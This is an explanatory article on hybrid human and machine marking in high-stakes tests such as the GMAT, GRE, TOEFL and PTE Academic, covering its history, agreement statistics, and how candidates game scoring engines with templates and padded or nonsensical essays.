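# Hybrid Human-Machine Marking in High-Stakes Tests: History, Costs and the Problem of Uncertain Scores

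## What is hybrid marking?

In hybrid marking, software and trained people together mark written or spoken answers in an examination. Testing organisations use it in university admission tests, tests of English as a foreign language and some school examinations. The division of labour varies widely. In some tests a person marks every answer and the software only finds doubtful marks, while in others the software marks nearly everything and people see a small share.

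The GRE is an admission test for graduate schools run by ETS, an American non-profit organisation. A trained person reads each essay and marks it on a six-point "holistic" scale. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* explains that this means one mark for the overall quality of the essay. E-rater, a program that ETS developed, computes its own mark from features of the text. Under the procedure that Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe, ETS then compares the two marks. If they are close, the human mark stands. If they are too far apart, a second person reads the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks, so that a 4 and a 5 become 4.5. In both cases, the program's mark is not part of the score.

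### The terms

*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) defines a constructed response as a task where candidates must construct an answer instead of selecting one. Its examples include essays, speeches and works of art. Hybrid marking is used mostly for essays, shorter written answers and recorded speech.

An examiner is a trained person who marks written or spoken answers. American writers usually say "rater" or "reader", and British writers say "marker". A scoring engine is software that marks such answers. The NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines automated scoring as scoring by computer with "a rules-based approach". That definition is too narrow for current engines, many of which contain no marking rules written by a person.

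The US National Academies define a high-stakes test as one whose results have important, direct consequences for the people, programmes or institutions tested. Zhang (2013), a researcher at ETS, gives college admission, graduation and sanctions against schools as examples of decisions based on such tests. A test can be high-stakes for a school even if it matters little to the pupils who take it.

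### Why essays and speech are costly to mark

A machine can mark a multiple-choice paper quickly, cheaply and consistently. Livingston acknowledges this in *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, but explains that other kinds of questions are used because many of the skills schools teach are too complex for multiple-choice questions to measure well. Somebody then has to read or listen to every answer, and the organisation has to recruit, train and monitor enough people to finish before results are due.

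Examiners also disagree. The statistician F. Y. Edgeworth pointed out in 1890 that a candidate whose real mark, as settled by a jury of competent examiners, was just above 80 might by accident receive 63 and lose honours. In an ETS study published in 1961 by Paul Diederich and colleagues, 53 distinguished readers marked 300 papers without any criteria. Their agreement was poor, partly because they valued different things. Of the two most sharply defined groups of readers, one cared about ideas and the other about mechanics.

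Agreed criteria and training reduce this problem without removing it, which is why many large examinations came to use two examiners who marked without seeing each other's marks. If the two examiners' errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging their marks shrinks the typical error by a factor of √2, or about 29 per cent. Averaging does not remove a weakness that both examiners share, such as a liking for long essays. Comparing the two marks can also reveal mistakes. On the GRE, ETS used to have two examiners read each essay and brought in a third when their marks differed by more than one point. This further human marking after a disagreement is called adjudication.

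If two examiners read each essay, a test with 100,000 candidates and two essays each needs 400,000 readings before any adjudication. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* (International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers, 2022) list lower cost, faster results and shortages of examiners as the practical reasons for automating, and consistency as a benefit to measurement.

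Most scripts in England are marked by a single examiner. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 paper from the English examinations regulator Ofqual, Joanna Williamson explains that examination boards have a narrow window for marking and do not consider it feasible to mark every script twice. A second examiner normally sees a script only during quality checks or after an enquiry about the result. An engine replaces a second examiner on a test like the GRE, but in England it could supply a second mark that most scripts do not get.

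### How an engine comes to give marks

The simplest engines use rules written by a programmer and don't learn. If the answer to a science question is "oxygen", a rule can give one mark for that word, and the programmer mainly has to decide which misspellings to accept and whether "O" counts. Essays need a different approach, and developers have three main ones.

The oldest is to choose measurable features of the text and fit them to human marks. ITC/ATP describe three steps. Developers first clean up the text, which already takes some care, since correcting the spelling is harmless in a history answer and wrecks a spelling test. They then compute features, such as measures of grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. Finally they take a sample of answers that examiners have already marked, typically thousands per question and ideally with two independent marks on each, and find the weights that make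 the features predict those marks best. They hold back part of the sample to test the result. An invented engine with two features might end up with this formula:

mark = 1.8 + 0.006 × (number of words) − 0.15 × (errors per 100 words)

An essay of 400 words with 4 errors per 100 words gets 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 3.6, which rounds to 4. The calculation is easy to follow, but its weakness is that it rewards padding. Another 200 words of padding with the same rate of errors would raise the score to 4.8, which rounds to 5. Longer essays do tend to get higher marks from human markers, so including length improves the prediction. Williamson counts whether to include such features among designers' important decisions.

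Neural networks work without chosen features. A network is a long chain of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers, often millions or more. Developers convert a marked essay into numbers, run it through the network, compare the output with the examiner's mark and adjust the network slightly to reduce the difference. They repeat this many times over the whole sample. They can start from scratch, or take a language model already trained on a huge body of general text, such as Google's BERT, and train it further on marked answers, which is called fine-tuning. The network can pick up patterns that no designer thought of. But nobody, including its developers, can simply read off why an essay got a 4, so it takes separate investigation to find out whether the patterns have anything to do with good writing. The network can also learn any prejudice in the examiners' marks, as can a system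 that uses chosen features.

The third method needs no marked sample. Developers give a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the mark scheme and the candidate's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and ask it for a mark. Williamson sees its appeal for examinations in England in particular, because boards there write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, so there are rarely any marked answers to train on. Unlike a trained engine, the model may give the same answer different marks on different runs, and researchers have observed this even with settings meant to prevent it. It has learned no bias from the examiners, but it may have absorbed some from its general training text, which the testing organisation does not control and usually cannot inspect. Williamson also reports research from 2024 and 2025 in which essay engines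 trained for one question still tended to beat general-purpose models, though the models used in such comparisons date quickly.

Marking speech takes an extra step. A speech recogniser first turns the recording into a transcript, and the engine can then treat vocabulary and grammar much as it would in an essay, while rate of speech, pronunciation and fluency are measured from the sound itself. Transcription can introduce errors. If the recogniser mishears a strong accent, the engine marks words that the candidate never spoke. Bad recordings and second voices in the room can also cause errors. Handwriting poses a similar problem, and most scripts in the English examinations that Ofqual regulates are handwritten. Williamson warns that recognisers built on language models can output common words instead of an exact transcription and "correct" what look like mistakes, which could hide the errors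 that an examiner would penalise.

### Five ways to divide the work

The ITC and ATP, whose guidelines ATP last updated in July 2025, distinguish five arrangements for live marking. Williamson repeats the list in the Ofqual paper:

1. Full automation, where the engine marks every answer and nobody reviews its marks.
2. Full automation with a human check, where the engine marks every answer and people look over part of its work, for instance by re-marking a sample.
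3. Partially automated marking, where the engine marks most answers and some go to examiners instead.
4. Combined marking, where every answer gets a mark from both an engine and an examiner.
5. Fully human marking.

Hybrid marking covers everything between fully human and fully automated marking. The GRE procedure is an example of combined marking, in which the engine's mark may be either a check score, used only to test the examiner's mark, or a contributory score, averaged or weighted into the result. In partially automated marking, much depends on how the organisation chooses which answers examiners mark, whether at random, by fixed rules or by the engine's confidence in its own marks.

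An organisation can also choose a different arrangement for each question. In TIMSS, an international study of pupils' mathematics and science, algorithms mark many of the constructed responses, but people still mark the questions where pupils' answers vary too widely for algorithms to process reliably (*Automated and Human Scoring*, 2024). Williamson considers having the engine mark some qualities of a single answer and an examiner the others, but warns that this could reward the same merit twice.

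Some arrangements do not fit neatly into the numbered list. For example, statisticians might monitor the engine's marks for odd patterns while no examiner reads any answers. Williamson asks whether that counts as human review and leaves the question open. It is a borderline case if hybrid marking means that people help to decide or check marks, and a candidate told that "humans review the marking" would probably have imagined something else.

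### Measuring agreement

To judge an engine, researchers usually compare its marks with an examiner's marks on the same answers. They use four basic measures.

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two marks are the same. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by at most one point, so it includes the exact matches. Some papers count only differences of exactly one point as adjacent, which makes their figures look much lower. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together. It ignores severity, so an engine that marked every answer exactly one point below the human marker would have a correlation of 1 and an exact agreement of zero. Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the two marks, and it is in the units of the marks. Because the differences are squared, a single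 error of three points weighs as much as nine errors of one point.

Adjacent agreement makes an engine look better than the other three measures do. Examiners give most essays a mark in the middle of the scale, and a middle mark is within a point of most of the marks given. Suppose that examiners give marks from 1 to 6 in the proportions below, and that an engine gives every essay a 4, regardless of its content.

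| Examiners' mark | Share of essays | Engine's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 5% | 4 | 2 |

The engine's exact agreement is 40 per cent, and its adjacent agreement, which counts marks within one point, is 85 per cent (25 + 40 + 20). Two people who gave marks at random in the same proportions would agree within a point about 70 per cent of the time.

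The other measures are less misleading. The engine's marks never vary, so a correlation cannot be computed. Its root mean square error is 1.07 points, about what giving every essay the average mark would produce. Researchers also use a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side awards each mark, and the engine's kappa is exactly zero.

This matters for the thresholds that testing organisations set. One of the ITC/ATP's sample criteria is that 90 per cent of engine and human marks should lie within one point of each other. The always-4 engine misses that by only five percentage points, and a similar engine could pass on a shorter scale. With marks from 1 to 4, an engine that always gave a 3 would be more than a point out only on essays that deserve a 1, so it would pass whenever those made up less than a tenth of the total. Two of the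 other sample criteria are stricter: exact agreement of at least 70 per cent, or exact agreement no more than 5 per cent below the rate between two examiners. The second allows for questions on which even good examiners often differ.

Adjacent agreement allows a one-point difference, the same margin that traditionally decided whether a third examiner had to read an essay. If a testing organisation used the always-4 engine to check single examiners with that margin, only the 15 per cent of essays marked 1, 2 or 6 would go to a second examiner, whether or not those marks were sound. The marking would appear to be in good order, but the check would never catch an examiner who wrongly gave a 3, 4 or 5.

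## How did testing organisations come to pair machines with examiners?

In December 1964 Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut who had once taught high school English, began Project Essay Grade (PEG), an attempt to mark essays by computer. The College Entrance Examination Board, the body responsible for the SAT, paid for a pilot from February 1965, and the US Office of Education gave much more money in June 1966. The first large examination to use such a program on live essays did so 34 years after Page began, and it paired the program with a human marker.

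### Project Essay Grade

A computer could not measure the qualities teachers value in an essay, so Page used it to count features that tend to go with them. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he coined "trin" for an intrinsic quality, such as apt choice of words, and "prox" for a countable stand-in, such as the share of uncommon words. His first program counted 30 proxes in 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. At least four teachers had marked each essay, and Page used regression to fit the weights of the proxes to their marks.

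The most useful proxes were crude. Average word length correlated with the teachers' marks at .51, variation in word length at .53, and the number of common words at −.48. All 30 proxes together reached .71, and a revision in May 1967 raised this to about .77.

Page also fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others by different pupils. He then set the program's marks beside those of four teachers and invited readers to guess which of the five judges was the computer. The ten correlations between pairs of judges ran from .44 to .61, so readers had little basis for picking out the program. Matching the teachers was an easy standard to meet, however, since their marks correlated with each other at only about .5.

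Critics told Page that a machine might be able to judge spelling and grammar but would fail on originality. In 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers to each essay. The same 30 proxes predicted the ratings for creativity (a correlation of .71) about as well as those for mechanics (.69). This shows that the essays teachers call creative also tend to have, for example, longer words. But the critics were worried about the unusually original pupil, and a correlation across 256 ordinary essays is almost no evidence of how a machine would mark that pupil's work. Page also acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order.

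*Look Upon Ayodha*, an internal ETS memorandum (Davis, 1965), discussed three papers that Page's group had given at a conference that year. But no testing organisation adopted PEG, mainly because candidates wrote by hand, and Page's clerks had to type every essay onto punched cards before the computer could process it. At 40 words a minute, typing a 400-word essay takes ten minutes, longer than an experienced examiner needs to mark it. Page put the program aside. "The technology was not there," he told the journalist Debra Viadero three decades later.

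By then Ellis Page was at Duke University and had started again, this time with typed essays. Viadero (1995) reported in *Magic Marker* that ETS gave him 1,314 essays from Praxis, a licensing examination for new teachers. He used 1,014 to tune the program. Six people marked each of the other 300, and ETS kept those marks from him until the experiment ended. PEG's marks correlated at about .88 with the average of the six, and they predicted that average better than the combined marks of two or three people did. This is much better evidence than the 1967 comparison, because the average of six examiners' marks is far more reliable than one examiner's mark.

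One student who tried the program got a high mark for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club was too dangerous because of rabid aardvarks, sharks in the swimming pools and tsunamis. Page's team replied that few candidates would risk this in a real examination, and that the computer could flag odd essays for a person to read. Page still advised that, for the time being, at least one person should read every essay the computer marked. So by 1995 he had proposed both main forms of hybrid marking, in which an examiner reads either every answer or only the flagged ones. Testing organisations first tried the more cautious form, with an examiner reading every answer.

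### The GMAT and e-rater, 1999

The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC) owns the GMAT, the admission test for business schools, and in the late 1990s ETS ran it on GMAC's behalf. Candidates already typed their two 30-minute essays at a computer, which removed the obstacle that had stopped Page. Two examiners marked each essay on a six-point scale, and a third read it if their marks differed by more than one point.

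ETS built its own engine, e-rater, and tried a prototype on GMAT essays. In *Computer Analysis of Essay Content for Automated Score Prediction*, Burstein, Braden-Harder and colleagues (1998) reported exact or adjacent agreement with examiners on 95 per cent of 275 essays held back from the engine's development. Agreement was 93 per cent on a further 282 essays, all responses to "issue" questions.

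An analysis in 2004 found that 87 per cent of GMAT candidates scored 3, 4 or 5, so an engine that gave every essay a 4 would have been within one point about 87 per cent of the time. The prototype was clearly better than that, but by much less than the figure of 95 per cent suggests.

GMAC decided to start using e-rater on 10 February 1999. Its vice president for assessment and research, Frederic McHale, told *The Daily Pennsylvanian* that March that GMAC had let several companies try their programs on GMAT essays and was "quite impressed" with e-rater's results. *GMAT adds computer grading* (Hopkins, 1999), an article in a Kansas student newspaper, reported that the computer would replace the second person who marked each essay. GMAC kept the old rule for disagreements, so another examiner still read the essay if the two marks were more than a point apart.

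The live version could compute more than 50 features of an essay and used eight to twelve of them for any one question, after training on about 270 marked essays for that question. "It doesn't relate arguments," Jill Burstein, who helped to create it, told the newspaper, and a candidate could hand in good paragraphs in the wrong order without the program detecting it. McHale said 97 per cent of essays did not need a third reading, and Burstein said the rate had been about the same with two examiners.

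That equal rate was the practical case for the change, because GMAC could drop one of the two human readings of every essay without sending more essays to adjudication. But e-rater could not fully replace the second examiner, who could follow an essay's argument and object that it made no sense. From February 1999 only one person per essay could make that objection, unless the human and machine marks differed by more than a point.

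The stated reasons were money and speed. McHale called the marking "so labor-intensive that its cost is too high", and candidates had been waiting two to three weeks for their scores. The size of the saving is less certain than press reports suggested. Salon's *Essay questions* (1999) reported 800,000 essays a year from 400,000 applicants. But Boing Boing (2004) quoted a *Washington Post* report that e-rater had marked just over 2 million essays between 1999 and August 2004, a little under 400,000 a year. That fits the 200,000 applicants that the journalist Jon Marcus mentioned in 1999, so Salon's figure was probably about double the true one. Either way, ETS needed several hundred thousand fewer readings by examiners each year.

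### How people reacted

Much of the published reaction was hostile, and most of the criticism concerned originality. *Grading with gadgets* (1999), an editorial in The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper in Washington, compared the plan to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and argued that a program searching for the words and phrases of a "good" argument might miss an essay's creativity. The Village Voice's *Bubble Economy* reported that academics and education activists feared such software would reduce creative argument to "formulaic drivel".

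The first of these worries is that the engine will mark an unusual essay too low. The GMAT's design partly dealt with this, since an examiner also read every essay, and a second examiner was brought in if the first differed from the engine by more than a point. The second worry is that candidates will change how they write once they know that a program is marking them. An extra examiner does little about that if coaching schools teach everybody the same formula. The second worry turned out to matter more, though it caused trouble in a different test.

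Admissions staff were calmer. Alex Brown of the Wharton School told the Pennsylvania newspaper that he was "not particularly" concerned, since Wharton received the essays and could reread them. Frank Hubbard, a Marquette University academic who had worked as a scoring leader on the GMAT, wrote about the engine in *e-rating*, a post to an academic mailing list in May 1999 (Hubbard, 1999). He said that it had cut examiners' hours and that scores came back faster. But from his conversations with programme directors, he thought that they rarely used the essays because the score was so easy to rely on.

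The essay was also the GMAT section that was the weakest predictor of the outcomes the test was meant to forecast. Across 277 studies from 1997 to 2004, essay scores had an average correlation of .18 with those outcomes, compared with .32 for the verbal section and .33 for the quantitative section. This made the essay a fairly safe place for GMAC to try a scoring engine, though GMAC may not have chosen it for that reason.

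### A new engine for the GMAT, 2006

The GMAT got a new essay-scoring engine because it changed contractors. In January 2006 the testing company ACT took over developing and scoring the test from ETS. ACT's bid included IntelliMetric, an engine made by Vantage Learning. GMAC wanted evidence before it approved the subcontract, and Rudner, Garcia and Welch (2005) provided it in *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*. Two of the three worked for GMAC and the third for ACT, so the evaluation was not independent.

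The study began with six GMAT questions. Vantage received about 270 marked essays per question for training and then marked 500 more without seeing the examiners' marks. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple statistical program that used only word counts.

| Measure, across six questions | Two examiners | IntelliMetric and examiner | Word counts and examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 54–62% | 54–62% | 24–31% |
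| Exact or adjacent agreement | 94–98% | 96–98% | 70–77% |
| Average correlation | .83 | .83 | .46 |

A larger trial covered 101 questions, with 400 training essays and 100 test essays for each. Exact agreement averaged 58 per cent, ranging from 42 per cent on the worst question to 80 per cent on the best, and exact or adjacent agreement averaged 97 per cent. On nearly every question, IntelliMetric's marks were more bunched around the middle than the examiners'. This is common in engines fitted to human marks, and it means that an engine's marks are most likely to be inaccurate for the very best and very worst essays.

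Rudner and her colleagues mixed 78 invalid essays in with the study's real ones. IntelliMetric flagged all 18 that copied the question or repeated the same text. It did badly on the other 60, which were proper essays on the wrong topic, though nobody had asked Vantage to build a check for those. GMAC did not consider this a serious problem for an engine used alongside examiners, who would read every essay and notice. The study did not compare IntelliMetric with e-rater, so it can't show whether the GMAT's marking got better or worse in 2006.

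### The GRE, TOEFL and Cambridge

ETS moved more slowly with its own tests. In 2004 it was still considering e-rater for the GRE and for TOEFL, its test of English for foreign students. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, described pairing examiners with the engine as a "suitable compromise". Testing organisations would pay for fewer human readings, and critics would know that a person was still involved.

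Brent Bridgeman had tested the options on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE's writing section twice. He measured how well each way of marking one sitting predicted the score from the other, which came entirely from human marks. The prediction was within half a point for 76.6 per cent of people when two examiners marked each essay, and for 72.9 per cent when only one did. The best result, 77.7 per cent, came from averaging one examiner's mark with e-rater's. When e-rater was used only to check the examiner's mark, and a second examiner was called in about 15 per cent of the time, the figure was 75.5 per cent.

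The contributory score performed slightly better statistically than the check score. Monaghan and Bridgeman suggested the check score for anyone uncomfortable with a machine's mark counting towards a person's result. ETS later used both methods, introducing e-rater as a check on the GRE in 2008 and beginning to count its marks alongside an examiner's on TOEFL essays in 2009.

Machine marking of speech, which first requires speech recognition, came later. Cambridge's English examinations organisation began work on a speech engine in 2012. That work led to Linguaskill, an online test in which the engine marks first.

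### PTE Academic starts from the other end

Pearson, the British education company, launched the Pearson Test of English Academic in 2009. Universities use it for admission, and the British, Australian and New Zealand governments accept it for visas. Unlike the GMAT, it used engines to mark essays and recorded speech from the beginning.

For writing, Pearson used the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which psychologists at the University of Colorado had developed over ten years from a computer model of how people learn about words (Viadero, 1998). Peter Foltz, one of its three developers, told Viadero that they did not see it as a replacement for teachers. For speech, Pearson used Versant. To train both engines, Pearson collected answers from more than 10,000 people, who between them spoke 126 first languages, and had examiners mark the answers.

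Pearson's *How do you know PTE Academic's computer marking works?* gives the company's early argument for computer marking. People write the questions and mark the sample answers, the computer learns from those marks, and Pearson lets it mark live tests once its marks correlate highly with the human ones. Examiners marked live answers only when the computer could not do so reliably, for instance because a recording was too quiet.

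The engine also had a rule, which Pearson calls a content gatekeeper, that gave zero to any answer that was off topic, too short, unintelligible or not in English. Candidates and their coaches learned to get past it. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes how a test preparation industry grew up around PTE as its scores were used for more decisions, including permanent residency in Australia. Coaches sold templates, which were ready-made answers with gaps. A candidate memorised a generic essay and inserted the topic where it was needed. For a question that asked candidates to describe a picture aloud, one template consisted largely of the sentence "I can see" followed by a colour or a number, which some people chose before they had seen the picture.

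This is close to what the GMAT's critics had feared in 1999, except that the formula came from coaches who were guessing at what the engine rewarded. Hughes and Clesham, who wrote the paper for Pearson, concede that a good template can also look relevant to a human examiner, who cannot recognise it without having seen it before. Every large English test with an essay has the same problem.

Pearson's first remedy, in 2022, was more automation. It built detectors that compared each answer with a store of known templates and gave it a "gaming score" from 0 to 1. If the score was above a set threshold, the system gave the answer zero without human review. Pearson tested the written detector on 2,000 essays and the spoken one on 1,000 recordings, with two examiners judging each answer independently.

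| Detector | Answers | Both examiners gave the same verdict | Flagged by the system but by neither examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2,000 | 1,530 (76.5%) | 16 |
| Speaking | 1,000 | 823 (82.3%) | 0 |

Pearson then rechecked the 16 essays, found a lot of template text in each, and ruled that the detector had been right about all of them. These numbers are reassuring for honest candidates, but incomplete. The comparison excludes the hard cases, the 470 essays and 177 recordings on which the examiners disagreed. Pearson also knew, when it rechecked the 16 essays, that the system had flagged them. Hughes and Clesham give no figure for the templates that the detector missed, but it must have missed some, because they say Pearson deliberately set the threshold high to avoid punishing innocent people.

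That was the reason Pearson gave for bringing in examiners. A system working alone can safely act only on flagrant cases, and people are better placed to decide the unclear ones if they know what the detector found. Hughes and Clesham add that "we are more comfortable with humans making" some decisions. From 4 November 2024, an examiner marked the content of every answer to two speaking questions, Describe Image and Retell Lecture, according to *LATEST UPDATE*, a notice from the consultancy Western Overseas. The phrase "templated responses" came up at least 37 times in the webinar where Pearson explained the change, according to *The PTE now has human raters*, a post on the blog TOEFL Resources.

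The rule for disagreements is stricter than the GMAT's. If the examiner's content mark differs from the engine's at all, a senior examiner decides. Under the 2024 design, the first examiner also saw a label summarising the detector's evidence as significant, some, or little to none. The label helps with unfamiliar templates, but it means the examiner's mark is no longer an independent check on the detector. Pearson told candidates in 2025 that the examiner "will only see your response", so it is unclear whether examiners still see the labels.

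Before the launch, Pearson compared speaking scores under the old and new rules for 998 people in a trial, and the two sets of scores correlated at .95. This shows that most people's scores would hardly move, but not that the new scores were more accurate for the few whose scores did. People in the trial also presumably had less reason to memorise a template than people who needed a visa.

On 7 August 2025 Pearson extended human marking to seven of the test's 22 question types, two of them new. Pearson (2025) again said the purpose was to better detect copied or unoriginal answers. *PTE changes 2025* (Pearson, 2025), written for candidates, describes human review as "a small part of the process" that serves only to validate the AI's score.

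Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners* suggests that it is a larger part than that. In its table of weights, the seven question types carry about 54 per cent of the overall score, and roughly three quarters of both the speaking and the writing scores. Examiners mostly judge only the content of these answers, but if the final content mark is zero, the candidate gets nothing for the answer, however good the grammar or pronunciation.

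Pearson did not let examiners mark pronunciation or fluency, and it promoted its test by promising candidates that no person would judge their accent. In 1999 GMAC could answer its critics by pointing out that a person still read every essay, but Pearson had to reassure people who had chosen its test partly because no person would be listening.

### From checking the examiner to checking the machine

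GMAC dropped the essay from the GMAT edition it launched in late 2023, so the first test to use an engine no longer needs one. That same year, Texas began using an engine for the first marking of written answers in its state school tests, with examiners re-marking a share of them. The Texas tests, Linguaskill and the changes to PTE are part of a shift towards engines doing most of the marking.

| From | Test | Who marks first | What the other side does |
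|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | GMAT | Examiner and engine, on every essay | Another examiner reads the essay if they differ by more than a point |
| 2008 | GRE | Examiner | Engine checks the examiner |
| 2009 | TOEFL essays | Examiner and engine | Both marks count |
| 2009 | PTE Academic | Engine | Examiners mark only answers the engine cannot handle |
| 2023 | Texas school tests | Engine | Examiners re-mark a share of answers |
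| 2024 | PTE Academic | Engine | Examiners mark content on two question types |
| 2025 | PTE Academic | Engine | Examiners mark content on seven question types |

When an examiner marks first, a person reads every answer and the engine checks for marking errors. When the engine marks first, a person reads an answer only if a rule refers it, so a fault the rule does not cover can go unnoticed throughout the examination. Templated answers in PTE went undetected in roughly this way until Pearson looked for them. Engine-first marking became possible as engines improved, and it appealed to testing organisations because of the cost of examiners.

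Examiners have not always made the final decision. In 2022 Pearson let its detectors give PTE answers zero on their own, and the engine alone still marks pronunciation and fluency. On the GMAT, however, another examiner settled large disagreements, and on PTE a second examiner now settles every disagreement about content in the seven double-marked question types. If a PTE candidate appeals, two examiners re-mark every extended answer without the engine, a third decides where they differ, and the new result replaces the old one even if it is lower.

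## Why were examiners kept in high-stakes marking?

Testing organisations adopted engines to save money and time, and on ordinary essays the engines' marks soon agreed with examiners' marks about as often as examiners' marks agreed with each other. Testing organisations and regulators have still given several reasons for keeping examiners. Some concern the accuracy of marks and others concern who has the right to decide a candidate's result, and a marking system can satisfy one kind of reason but not the other.

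### Acceptance

Page and Petersen (1995), in *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading*, sorted the objections to machine marking into three groups, which Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, later summarised. The humanistic objection is that a computer will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does, so people should reject its judgement out of hand. The defensive objection is that an engine works only while candidates write in good faith, and that playful or hostile ones could fool it. The construct objection is that the things a computer counts are not what matters in an essay. ("Construct" is the testing profession's word for the ability that a test is meant to measure.)

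Viadero reported Page and Petersen's point that two human judges agree only weakly. This does not answer the humanistic objection, which holds that only a human reader may judge writing, whether or not readers agree.

Attali and Burstein, who worked on e-rater at ETS, conceded that this objection might be the hardest to reconcile. They wrote that in the meantime some high-stakes tests, such as the GMAT, dealt with it "by including a human rating in the assessment of all essays".

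Their own results make it hard to read this as a point about accuracy. Among candidates who had written more than one essay, e-rater's marks were significantly more reliable than examiners' marks, meaning that a candidate's mark on one essay better predicted their mark on another. They also estimated that the "true-score correlation", the correlation between engine and human marks after removing the random error in both, was close to perfect. If both findings held for every candidate, a testing organisation that wanted a more accurate score would probably do better to have the engine mark a second essay than to pay an examiner to mark the first.

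A machine's marks can be consistent and still be wrong for some candidates. Attali and Burstein note that marking by length alone can agree with examiners almost as well as a second examiner does. They also cite a 2002 study by Powers and colleagues, in which e-rater's marks correlated somewhat less well than examiners' marks with evidence of people's writing from outside the test. So the human rating may have added some accuracy, but ETS's researchers presented it mainly as a way to get the scores accepted.

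Public acceptance is a respectable reason to keep examiners. An Ofqual article in Tes, the education magazine, says that students' legitimate expectations include marking by trained examiners who apply expert judgement. Williamson explains that such expectations can come from explicit promises or from established practice, and points to the strong reactions when England changed its assessment arrangements during the pandemic. Four days after students received their A-level grades in August 2020, the government abandoned the grades that a statistical model had adjusted. The comparison with machine marking is imperfect, since many students had good grounds for thinking their own grades were wrong and no engine had read their work, but it shows how quickly a government can lose control of an examination once the public stops believing in the process.

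If examiners are kept because students expect an expert to read their essays, an expert has to read every essay. The GRE meets this standard, but a test in which examiners re-mark only a sample does not, however accurate the engine is.

### What the engine does not measure

A hybrid test can answer the construct objection by having the examiner supply whatever the engine misses. Jing Xu makes this case for Cambridge's English tests in *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human*. Cambridge's engine assesses vocabulary partly by comparing each pair of neighbouring words in an answer with the pairs that learners at each level typically use. A candidate whose word pairs resemble those of advanced learners is probably an advanced learner. Xu calls this "doppelganger" logic and says it has limits with humour, wordplay, analogy and metaphor, where good writers differ from everybody else. IELTS, whose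 English test competes with PTE and TOEFL, says that engines marking speech handle pauses and speech rate easily but have more trouble with turn-taking, argument and implied meaning.

In a 2015 chapter that Williamson quotes, the ETS researchers Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang wrote that the main reason to include people in marking was that "human raters can understand what they read", which computers could not yet do.

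The statistics that testing organisations publish are almost useless for testing this claim. Suppose that one essay in 200 is fluent nonsense, and that the engine marks each of these two points too high. Suppose also that its root mean square error on all the other essays is 0.70 points. Adding the nonsense essays raises the figure to 0.71:

√(0.995 × 0.70² + 0.005 × 2²) ≈ 0.71

The engine would be badly wrong about 500 essays in every 100,000 and still pass an ordinary agreement test, so the errors would go unnoticed. Williamson also quotes a 2024 paper in which Dorsey and colleagues argue that engines typically evaluate only a small part of what a writing test is meant to measure, and that engine marks can correlate highly with human marks even when the two are based on different things.

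Coverage is therefore a valid reason to keep examiners for the sake of accuracy, but it supports having them read every answer, because an engine that cannot recognise a joke cannot refer answers containing jokes to an examiner.

The claim that machines cannot understand writing is less convincing now, however. A general-purpose language model in 2026 can explain a pun and point out that a paragraph makes no sense. But it is still difficult to find out why a machine gave a particular mark. Ofqual's rules require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a candidate's answer. Williamson observes that an examination board using a neural network would need extra research just to rule out that the engine had based its mark on only the first half of an answer.

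### Candidates who write for the machine

Les Perelman, who directed the writing programme at MIT and died in November 2025, spent about two decades attacking the marking of essays in large tests. In 2012 he showed that long, pretentious essays could get higher marks from e-rater than well-written ones. In 2014 he and students from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which produced grammatical but meaningless essays, and marking engines gave many of them high marks. In *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, he said of the engines that "they cannot tell gibberish from lucid writing".

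The design of e-rater explains why this worked. The version that Attali and Burstein describe judged vocabulary partly by how long and how rare the words were. It judged development by the average length of the essay's parts, such as the introduction and each main point. It judged organisation by comparing the essay with a five-paragraph model made up of an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. A missing part lowered this measure, while a fourth main point added nothing. None of these measures depended on whether the sentences were true or followed from one another.

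Perelman's wider complaint was about the evidence for engines. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he argued that matching examiners' marks did not prove that an engine measured writing, and cited Attali and Burstein in support. He had reason to be wary of examiners' marks too. In 2005 he had studied human-marked essays from the SAT, the American college admission test, and found that marks closely followed length and that essays lost nothing for factual errors. An examiner can notice that an essay is false or empty, but may not act on it when working quickly through hundreds of essays.

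ETS officials told *The New York Times* in 2012 that Perelman's advice was too complicated for most candidates to absorb, and that anyone who could follow it was using the kind of thinking the test set out to reward. Their defence is fair where the advice is to support each point, which improves an essay for any reader, but it is a poor defence of giving credit for a rare word where a common one would be better. ETS researchers later built a detector for BABEL essays.

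The best reply to Perelman is that he tested the engine by itself, using practice services in which no examiner read the essays. On the live GRE, an examiner would presumably give a BABEL essay a very low mark, and the engine's high mark would only bring in a second examiner, so the hybrid design would work as its defenders say.

Candidates cannot use a nonsense generator in the examination room, but they can memorise a template like those that coaches sold for PTE, and an examiner as well as a machine may accept it. Examiners therefore guard well against nonsense but much less well against coaching, which is the more common problem.

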